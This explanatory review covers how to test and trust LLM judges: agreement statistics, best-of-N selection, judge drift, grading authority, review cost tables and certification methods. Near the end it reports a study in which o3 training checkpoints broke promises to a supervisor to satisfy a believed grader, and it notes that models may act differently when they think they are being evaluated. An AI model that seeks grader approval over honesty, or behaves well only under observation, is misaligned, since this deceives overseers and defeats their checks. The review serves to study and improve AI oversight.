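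All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so leading models might do much better. A less strict cut-off would catch more real changes but also react to more harmless ones. A judge may also have detected that a claim had become bolder without giving it a different grade. Even so, a judge that misses two-thirds of the exaggerations people notice is a poor choice for reviewing research, and it would have looked excellent if tested only for stability.

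### A coefficient that describes the answers

Gold labels are expensive, so evaluators have looked for statistics they can calculate from a judge's verdicts alone. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which exam designers use to measure a test's internal consistency. It is high when people who get one question right also tend to get the others right. For a judge that marks answers against a checklist, the answers take the place of the people and the checklist items that of the questions.

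If the checklist has *K* items, *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of answers that satisfy item *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the total marks, then

KR-20 = [*K* / (*K* − 1)] × [1 − Σ*p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>) / *s*²]

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that this coefficient can carry almost no information about the judge. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 210 answers, and the software could read its verdicts on 180 of them. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold labels, which contain no errors.

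A scorer without errors gets such a mediocre coefficient because the coefficient depends on how much the answers differ in quality. The average answer satisfied 55% of the items, so the sum in the formula is about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 2.5. The variance of the correct totals was about 4.7. The coefficient is therefore (10/9) × (1 − 2.5/4.7), or about 0.52, and calculating it requires no judge's scores. In simulations where the judge always made errors on 4.7% of items, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied, an effect of range restriction.

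The near-perfect match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors tended to fall in the same answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent. A judge can therefore appear more reliable when its errors follow a pattern. Zhu found similar problems with two other borrowed statistics that need no gold labels. With a pass mark of five items, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right 93% of the time, yet its values on the two statistics, 0.60 and 0.81, were higher than the 0.54 and 0.78 for the scorer without errors.

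Comparing the verdicts with gold labels was much more informative. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked but missed only 0.1% of the items they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines might remove nearly a third of the errors. If every verdict missing because of unreadable output were counted as an error, the error rate would rise from 4.7% to 18.3%, which is the highest it could be.

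### Choosing the best of several answers

A judge test is useful if it predicts how well the judge will do its job. One common job is to pick the best of several answers to the same request. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 requests from a public chat site, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, a level many teams would accept.

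Landesberg then measured how much the judge's choices improved on picking at random:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

The judge's recovery was only 21%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The overall correlation was misleading because it mostly reflected differences between requests. Some requests got good responses from every model and others got poor ones, and the judge could tell these groups apart. That doesn't help it choose among responses to the same request, where its correlation with the reference scores was 0.27. Only 26% of the variance in the judge's scores, and 19% of the variance in the reference scores, was between responses to the same request. The part of the overall correlation that helps with choosing is therefore

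0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 of the 0.47 came from differences between requests.

Ties made the choice even harder. The judge used only about 20 of the available scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of comparisons. Asking it to compare two responses directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% to 61%, though some of the pairs were very easy. Direct comparison may not be worth the extra computation with four responses, because each request needs six comparisons. In a stricter trial that accounted for computation, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

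A test with easy cases can greatly overstate how well a judge will perform in practice. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at choosing among the plausible responses. Rescaling judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely also raised the overall correlation, by about 23% on average, but left recovery almost unchanged.

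Some judges do this much better. On a sample of 500 requests, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% recovery, with a correlation of 0.70 within requests, while Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19% recovery. All five judges in that comparison had a higher correlation overall than within requests. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so some of GPT-5.2's lead could come from favoring the kinds of responses that those scores rate highly. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can still be the right measure for ranking models across many requests.

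### Helping another model improve

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on tasks meant to improve a candidate model's work in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In its benchmark, JETTS, judges choose among ten complete answers, steer an answer while the candidate is writing it, and write criticism that the candidate can use to revise.

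For the first two jobs, JETTS scores a judge by how much of the possible improvement it achieves over the candidate's default answer, the one given without random variation. Suppose a candidate's default answer is right on 60% of problems, and at least one of its ten answers is right on 80%. A judge that picks a right answer on 64% gains 4 of the possible 20 points, so it scores 0.2. A negative score means the candidate would have done better without the judge.

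Skywork-Critic 70B was the best judge at choosing among ten answers, with a score of 0.177. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.039. On *RewardBench*, the two were only about 4 percentage points apart, so a team relying on that test could reasonably have picked the smaller one to save money. Zhou and colleagues suggest that *RewardBench* is easier because the two responses in each pair come from different models, and a judge can often pick the better one by its style. In JETTS, all ten answers come from the same model and look much alike.

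In mathematics, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer among the ten, which involves no judging. In programming, most judges made the results worse. Small judges could help much larger candidates follow instructions, but did not help them with mathematics.

Even after up to nine rounds of revision based on the judges' written criticism, the revised answers never beat both the candidate's default answer and the judge's choice from ten fresh answers. When the researchers read more than 100 revisions, they found that judges praised clear explanations that contained mistakes and objected to minor points of style in correct answers, which sometimes led the candidate to abandon a right answer. A test that checks only a judge's verdicts can't detect these problems with its criticism.

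These judges are now old and small, and current models probably write much more useful criticism. Even so, judges with nearly equal test scores can differ a great deal in actual use.

Other judge tests have predicted performance well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 versions of judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone. Versions with higher F1 scores ranked the agents more like people did, with a correlation of 0.90. Precision, the share of a judge's accepted attempts that actually succeeded, did not predict this agreement. A judge can achieve high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes, but it will then underrate agents whose successes are less obvious.

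*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models, which score another model's responses during training. It reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. The scores were less reliable for predicting the results of training, which also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family.

How a judge reports its verdicts can also affect a job without affecting the judge's test score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer rating scales often improved training results without consistently making the judgments more accurate. The ties Landesberg reported may explain this, since a judge that gives two responses the same score provides no reason to prefer either. Asking a judge to rate many responses at once saved money but generally made both its judgments and the training worse.

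These studies suggest that a test predicts a judge's performance well when it uses the same kind of task as the job and measures the decision the judge will make. Phone tasks were a good test for judges of phone agents, but telling two different models' responses apart was a poor test for choosing among ten similar answers from one model.

### How long a judge stays accurate

A judge that passes a well-designed test this year may do worse at judging next year's models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that the researchers had trained specifically as judges. They divided nine other models into an older, weaker group (which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems) and a newer, stronger group (42% to 50%). Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, in both orders, and had to pick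 the correct one both times.

The researchers trained each of three base models by three methods, using only answers from the older group. All nine resulting judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer group's answers than on the older group's. Stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect, so part of this drop could come from the difficulty of the task rather than the age of the training data.

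Retraining separates these explanations. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on the newer group's answers instead, accuracy on that group's answers rose by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The test answers were the same before and after, so the gain must have come from the training data. They also gave three of the old judges extra training on newer answers, rather than retraining them from scratch. This reduced the drop in accuracy for all three, leaving them 0.4 to 2.9 points less accurate on the newer answers than on the older ones.

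Retraining the judges on newer answers did little harm to their grading of the older group's answers, where they ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than the judges they replaced. A developer can therefore usually compare a new candidate with earlier ones by regrading everything with the updated judge.

New questions caused larger drops than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points, even though all the answers were new to them. If a judge's makers test it on questions they also used to train it, the result will overstate its accuracy on new questions. This matters less to someone who will use the judge only on a fixed benchmark and can train it on that benchmark's questions.

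The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and its judges had at most 24 billion parameters. General models that work as judges without special training haven't learned to recognise any particular generation's mistakes, so they may not become outdated in the same way. But Norman and colleagues point out that companies sometimes update the models behind their services without notice, and that their own results describe only the five weeks in which they ran the tests.

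Giving a judge the same labelled answers again will show whether the judge has changed. But a new candidate may make mistakes that the judge can't detect and that the old answers don't contain. Checking for these mistakes requires gold labels for some of the new candidate's own answers.

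## How much authority a measured accuracy supports

Judge tests measure how often a judge is wrong, but the acceptable error rate depends on how people use the verdicts. A judge that misses one bad answer in ten could be very useful to an editor who reads every answer. The same judge would be dangerous if its approval were enough to send medical advice to patients. Grading authority is how much a judge's verdicts determine what happens next. More authority requires stronger evidence, because errors then do more harm and fewer people can notice them.

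### From advice to final approval

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers to draft US government guidance, argues that a system with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. Using a model's judgments to rank or train other models falls between these two cases, and errors cause different harms in each use.

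| Use of the verdict | What an error costs | Who would notice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | Usually some of the person's time | The person, if they can check the advice | Whether people decide better with the judge than without it |
| Ranking models | A worse model chosen over a better one | Hardly anyone, because no single verdict stands out | The judge's error rates on each candidate |
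| Training signal | A mistake that the candidate learns and repeats | Nobody, until someone tests the candidate another way | Error rates on outputs from candidates trained to please the judge |
| Approval without review | The full harm of each bad output | Whoever suffers the harm | An upper limit on the share of approved outputs that are bad |

Bad advice does little harm only if the person recognises it. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who consulted a model identified relevant medical conditions far less often than the model did alone. A judge's own accuracy therefore doesn't show how well people will decide with its help. A developer could measure this by giving the judge's comments to half of a group of reviewers and comparing both halves' decisions with gold labels.

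Ranking models requires gold labels for each candidate, because a judge with high overall accuracy can still put the models in the wrong order if it grades some more leniently than others.

Using the judge in training is riskier because the candidate learns whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Error rates measured on ordinary outputs may soon be out of date, so the developer has to measure them again as training proceeds.

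Before letting a judge approve work alone, a developer needs evidence of how severe its errors are as well as how many it makes. The Princeton University researchers note that accuracy counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures, whereas aviation regulators set reliability targets according to the consequences of failure. The researchers also distinguish systems that always fail on the same tasks from systems that fail unpredictably. If a judge errs only on legal questions, a developer can send those to a lawyer, but this isn't possible when the errors follow no pattern.

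### A useful judge that is less accurate than no judge

Suppose a candidate produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. A judge catches 90 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge is 97.9% accurate. Approving every output without reading it would be 99% accurate, but it would release 100 unsafe outputs instead of 10. This useless policy scores higher because accuracy counts a false alarm as heavily as the release of an unsafe output.

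Only 31% of the flags are right, so blocking every flagged output would waste 198 safe ones. A person could review the flags instead. About one in 970 of the passed outputs is unsafe, and whether those need a second look depends on the cost of harm relative to the cost of review. If a reviewer catches every unsafe output, reviewing a group of outputs is worthwhile when

cost of harm / cost of one review > 1 / share of the group that is unsafe

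This ratio must exceed 3.2 for the flagged outputs and about 970 for the passed ones. Without a judge to sort the outputs, it would have to exceed 100. The table gives total costs if a review costs $5 and the judge's cost is negligible.

| Harm from each unsafe output released | No checks | People review only the flags | People review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | $1,540 | $50,000 |
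| $1,000 | $100,000 | $11,440 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000,000 | $1,001,440 | $50,000 |

Reviewing only the flags is the cheapest policy when the harm is between $16 and about $4,860. Below that range, reviewing the flags costs more than it saves. Above it, reviewing everything is cheapest, including what the judge passed, so the judge no longer saves any work.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they caught only 80% of the unsafe outputs the judge had passed, the harm would have to exceed about $6,070 to justify human review. They might catch fewer, because the cases a judge misses may also be hard for people.

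The calculation also depends on the candidate. If 10% of outputs were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, one passed output in 89 would be unsafe, and a second look would be worthwhile if an unsafe output would cause more than about $450 in harm. A developer therefore can't assume that a review policy set for one candidate suits the next.

The error rates themselves are uncertain. If the judge caught 90 of 100 unsafe outputs in a test, its true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%, and between one in 560 and one in 1,760 of the passed outputs would be unsafe. Finding those 100 unsafe outputs by random sampling would take about 10,000 human labels. Planting unsafe outputs takes fewer labels, but they may be easier to catch than real ones.

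### Certifying a candidate's failure rate

A regulator or customer may want to know whether a candidate fails less often than an agreed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test this with an imperfect judge. The method assumes the candidate fails too often, and certifies it only if there is strong evidence against that assumption.

1. People label a small random sample of outputs, and the judge grades the same sample. This provides estimates of *t*, the share of failures that the judge flags, and *w*, the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags.
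2. The evaluator takes the limit on failures, *α*, and works out what share of outputs the judge would flag if the candidate were exactly at that limit. This share is *A* = *w* + (*t* − *w*)*α*.
3. The judge grades a much larger sample of *N* outputs.
4. The evaluator certifies the candidate only if the share flagged is below

*A* − 1.645 × √[*A*(1 − *A*)/*N* + *α*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *α*)²*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*₀]

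Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of failures and good outputs that people found in the small sample. With the factor 1.645, a candidate exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of being certified. The last two terms allow for uncertainty about the judge, so the test is stricter when there are few human labels.

Suppose the limit is 25%, the candidate's true failure rate is 15%, and the judge has the error rates of the safety judge above. With 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, the judge would flag about 15% of outputs, well below the cut-off of about 20%. The next table compares this with a case where failures are rare.

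| | Common failures | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on failures | 25% | 2% |
| True failure rate | 15% | 1% |
| Human labels | 100 | 1,000 |
| Approximate chance of certification, human labels alone | 80% | 80% |
| Approximate chance of certification, with 10,000 verdicts | 99% | 53% |

The judge helps a great deal in the first case but does harm in the second, where only 1% of outputs are unsafe. At that rate, more than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms, so a small error in the estimate of *w* greatly affects the result. Feng and colleagues prove a condition that determines when a judge improves on human labels alone, and this judge does not meet it when failures are this rare. It is an excellent filter, but it does not work well with this method for certifying a low failure rate.

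The weighted correction that Dorner and colleagues studied would make better use of the same verdicts. By their formula, it would make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,380. Feng and colleagues found in experiments that corrections of this kind usually certified more of the acceptable candidates than their own method did. They still prefer their method because it makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps in seeing what is wrong with a judge and choosing a better one.

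The certificate covers only pass-or-fail verdicts on outputs like those sampled, and any bias in the human labels carries over to it. Its approximations may be poor when failures are very rare, as in the second column above. Evaluators have to choose the judge using separate data, because picking whichever judge looks best on the labelled sample raises the risk of certifying a bad candidate.

### Comparing the judge with the available people

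An imperfect judge can still be the best available grader, because the alternative might be a tired expert, a paid crowd-worker or nobody. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to compare a judge with human graders when there is no answer key. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees better with the others.

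Suppose the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out person on 80% of items, and the person matches them at least as well as the judge on 85%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the judge and the person often tie. The person is 5 points ahead, but the test gives the judge an allowance for its lower cost, which Calderon and colleagues set at 20 points against experts, 15 against skilled workers and 10 against crowd-workers. With 100 items, the judge's lead after the allowance would be statistically significant against an expert but not against a crowd-worker. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the people in this way.

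The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, but employers often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences. In such cases, a judge could pass with a 20-point allowance despite being noticeably worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to beat more than half of the people when the stakes are high. Reducing the allowance would also be sensible.

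At least one of the six models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of instructions. A pass on a whole dataset can hide important weaknesses. In describing skin lesions, every model tested passed on features involving colour but had trouble with shape, such as irregular borders. A clinic that cared about borders would need a separate result for them.

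*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the common case where different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how well the three labels agree. The judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for chance. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.56.

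Eighteen models took this test on up to 20 datasets each. They passed in 35% of 201 combinations, or 47% when each model could use the instructions that suited it best. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed at identifying opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set of texts about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90 and including even the best AI judge lowered it to 0.61.

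One dataset of photographs also had an answer key, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test was linked to accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, but it comes from a single, fairly objective task.

Passing the test can be meaningless if people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Even then, passing shows only that a judge can serve as one of three graders. Letting it grade alone is riskier, because no other grader's disagreement could reveal its mistakes.

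A judge that performs as well as human reviewers isn't necessarily good enough for every use. If the reviewers miss a fifth of dangerous outputs, a judge that misses as many may be unfit to approve outputs. But a judge that does worse than the reviewers may still be worth using if nobody would otherwise read the outputs.

### What the proposed rules leave out

*Reliability without Validity* ends with five steps to take before using a judge:

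1. Report agreement corrected for chance.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders.
3. Repeat every verdict at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeat consistency is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

These steps take little effort and would expose many poor judges, but they set no minimum for agreement. Llama 3.3 70B, which had a kappa of 0.28 on *JudgeBench*, could complete all five. The protocol also doesn't require testing the judge on the kind of output it will grade.

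The *LLJ Cards* by Chehbouni and colleagues cover how the judge is used in much more depth. Their 45 questions fall under five headings: the context, the criteria, trials of the judge, its final set-up and its evaluation. Some ask whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all, whose values the criteria reflect, and what harm a wrong result could cause. Others ask whether the trials included hard cases and how the designers decided to stop adjusting the judge. A developer could answer every question honestly and still deploy a bad judge, because the cards don't say which answers are unacceptable.

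Official guidance is similarly cautious about setting standards. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft on automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are preliminary and voluntary, and NIST took comments until 31 March. A later NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments.

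*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI bodies, builds on the January draft. It advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because automation can draw them towards whatever a machine scores easily. It also advises them to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, check the judge for bias, keep its logs, and adjust the set-up on different items from those used for the final results. The guidance mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out agents and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, where a judge's verdicts may have more serious consequences.

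Exam boards ask more of human markers, who have to mark real answers accurately enough to qualify and then face hidden checks throughout the job.

| What exam boards require | *Reliability without Validity* | Chehbouni and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial marking of real answers from the same exam | No, public benchmarks are enough | Asks how the designers made the test set | Yes, a representative sample |
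| A pass mark | Only for position bias, in some cases | No | No |
| Hidden checks during live marking | No | No, though it asks about maintenance plans | No, though it suggests periodic human review |
| Removal of poor markers, and re-marking | No | Asks about plans to retire the judge | Advises considering reruns when problems appear |

The safety example shows how much the right standard for a judge depends on the consequences of its errors, which is a good reason not to set one pass mark for all judges. But each developer could set a pass mark for a particular use before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily decide that whatever accuracy the judge achieved is sufficient.

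### When candidates respond to the judge

Giving a judge authority over training can change the outputs it grades. Suppose the developer in the safety example uses the judge to train the candidate until it no longer produces the 90 unsafe outputs that the judge caught. If safe outputs replace them, only the ten that the judge missed remain unsafe. The candidate is safer, but the judge now catches none of its unsafe outputs. The judge's accuracy is still 97.9%, because it still passes 98% of the safe ones. The developer needs a different judge, or people, to look for the remaining failures.

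The candidate might also learn to seek the grader's approval when it conflicts with what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. The training run aimed to raise the model's abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. For the other, they implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

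| Documents implied that the grader rewards | Early version breaks promise | Late version breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average over 14 other coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed coding style preferences more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed much less during training. This suggests that the later versions were not simply more responsive to the documents in general.

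The beliefs were artificial, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The versions tested also lacked the safety training released models normally receive, so the experiment doesn't show how often released models behave this way. But the comparison between early and late versions is strong evidence that training to raise a model's abilities can make it more sensitive to what its grader rewards.

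A judge that behaves well while it is being graded may not do so elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model which acts on its beliefs about the grader could score highly on safety tests and behave differently when it believes no grader is present. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the task itself because models sometimes recognised this as a test. The International Network warns that a model may behave differently when something suggests it is being evaluated, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention an evaluation. Evaluators should therefore take some of their samples from ordinary use, and keep the judge that trains a candidate separate from the one that approves it for release.

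### Requalifying after an update

A judge's authority should lapse when the evidence for it no longer applies. New instructions, a new candidate or a different kind of task can change a judge's error rates. So can an update to the judge model, which the company hosting it may make without notice. The International Network warns that the company may also serve a degraded version of the model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. It advises evaluators to record the model version, provider and settings, without which they can't tell what they validated.

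A newer model still needs to be checked as a judge, even if it scores higher on general tests. Princeton University researchers examined 14 leading models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the ability to anticipate failure improved only slightly. The researchers tested agents doing tasks, so their results are indirect evidence about judges.

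*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes a procedure for models already in use. A model must pass tests and then get a person's approval before it enters service, and it goes into quarantine if its behaviour drifts. When the AI judges that monitor it disagree, a person decides the case. The trial covered only 49 cases and used four small judges, which agreed with the correct answers only 52% to 69% of the time. Sending disagreements to a person is useful, but judges share many errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a case needs no human review.

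A developer who withdraws a judge's power to approve work after an update could still let it advise reviewers, then restore that power once it passes testing again. Comparing the updated judge with the old version takes relatively few gold labels, because when both give the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 200 of 10,000 outputs, gold labels for those 200 are enough to show which was right more often. The developer still needs labels from the other outputs to measure either version's accuracy.

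### The cost of checking

Developers use AI judges to avoid paying people, and a basic comparison with human graders can preserve most of those savings. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. If three people label each item at $5 a label, the comparison costs $1,500, or 3% of the cost of having one person review 10,000 outputs at the same rate.

If people already review a judge's flags, they find out how many are false alarms, so the developer only has to pay for extra labels on outputs that the judge passed.

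The objection has more force for those labels, because serious failures are rare. If people check 100 passed outputs and find them all safe, they can be fairly confident only that less than 3% of passed outputs are unsafe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 970 are unsafe, they would need to check about 2,900 and find none unsafe, which would cost $14,500. A small organisation may not be able to afford that for every update, and the International Network concedes that it is still unclear which checks evaluators with little money should do first.

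The expense of measuring a judge's error rate is a reason to give the judge less authority. If each unsafe output does $100,000 of harm, the ten that the judge misses cost a million dollars, and $14,500 is little to spend on finding out whether the judge is good enough. If the harm is small, the developer can accept much weaker evidence. A developer who can't afford to measure the error rate for a dangerous job can still use the judge to help the people who do that job.
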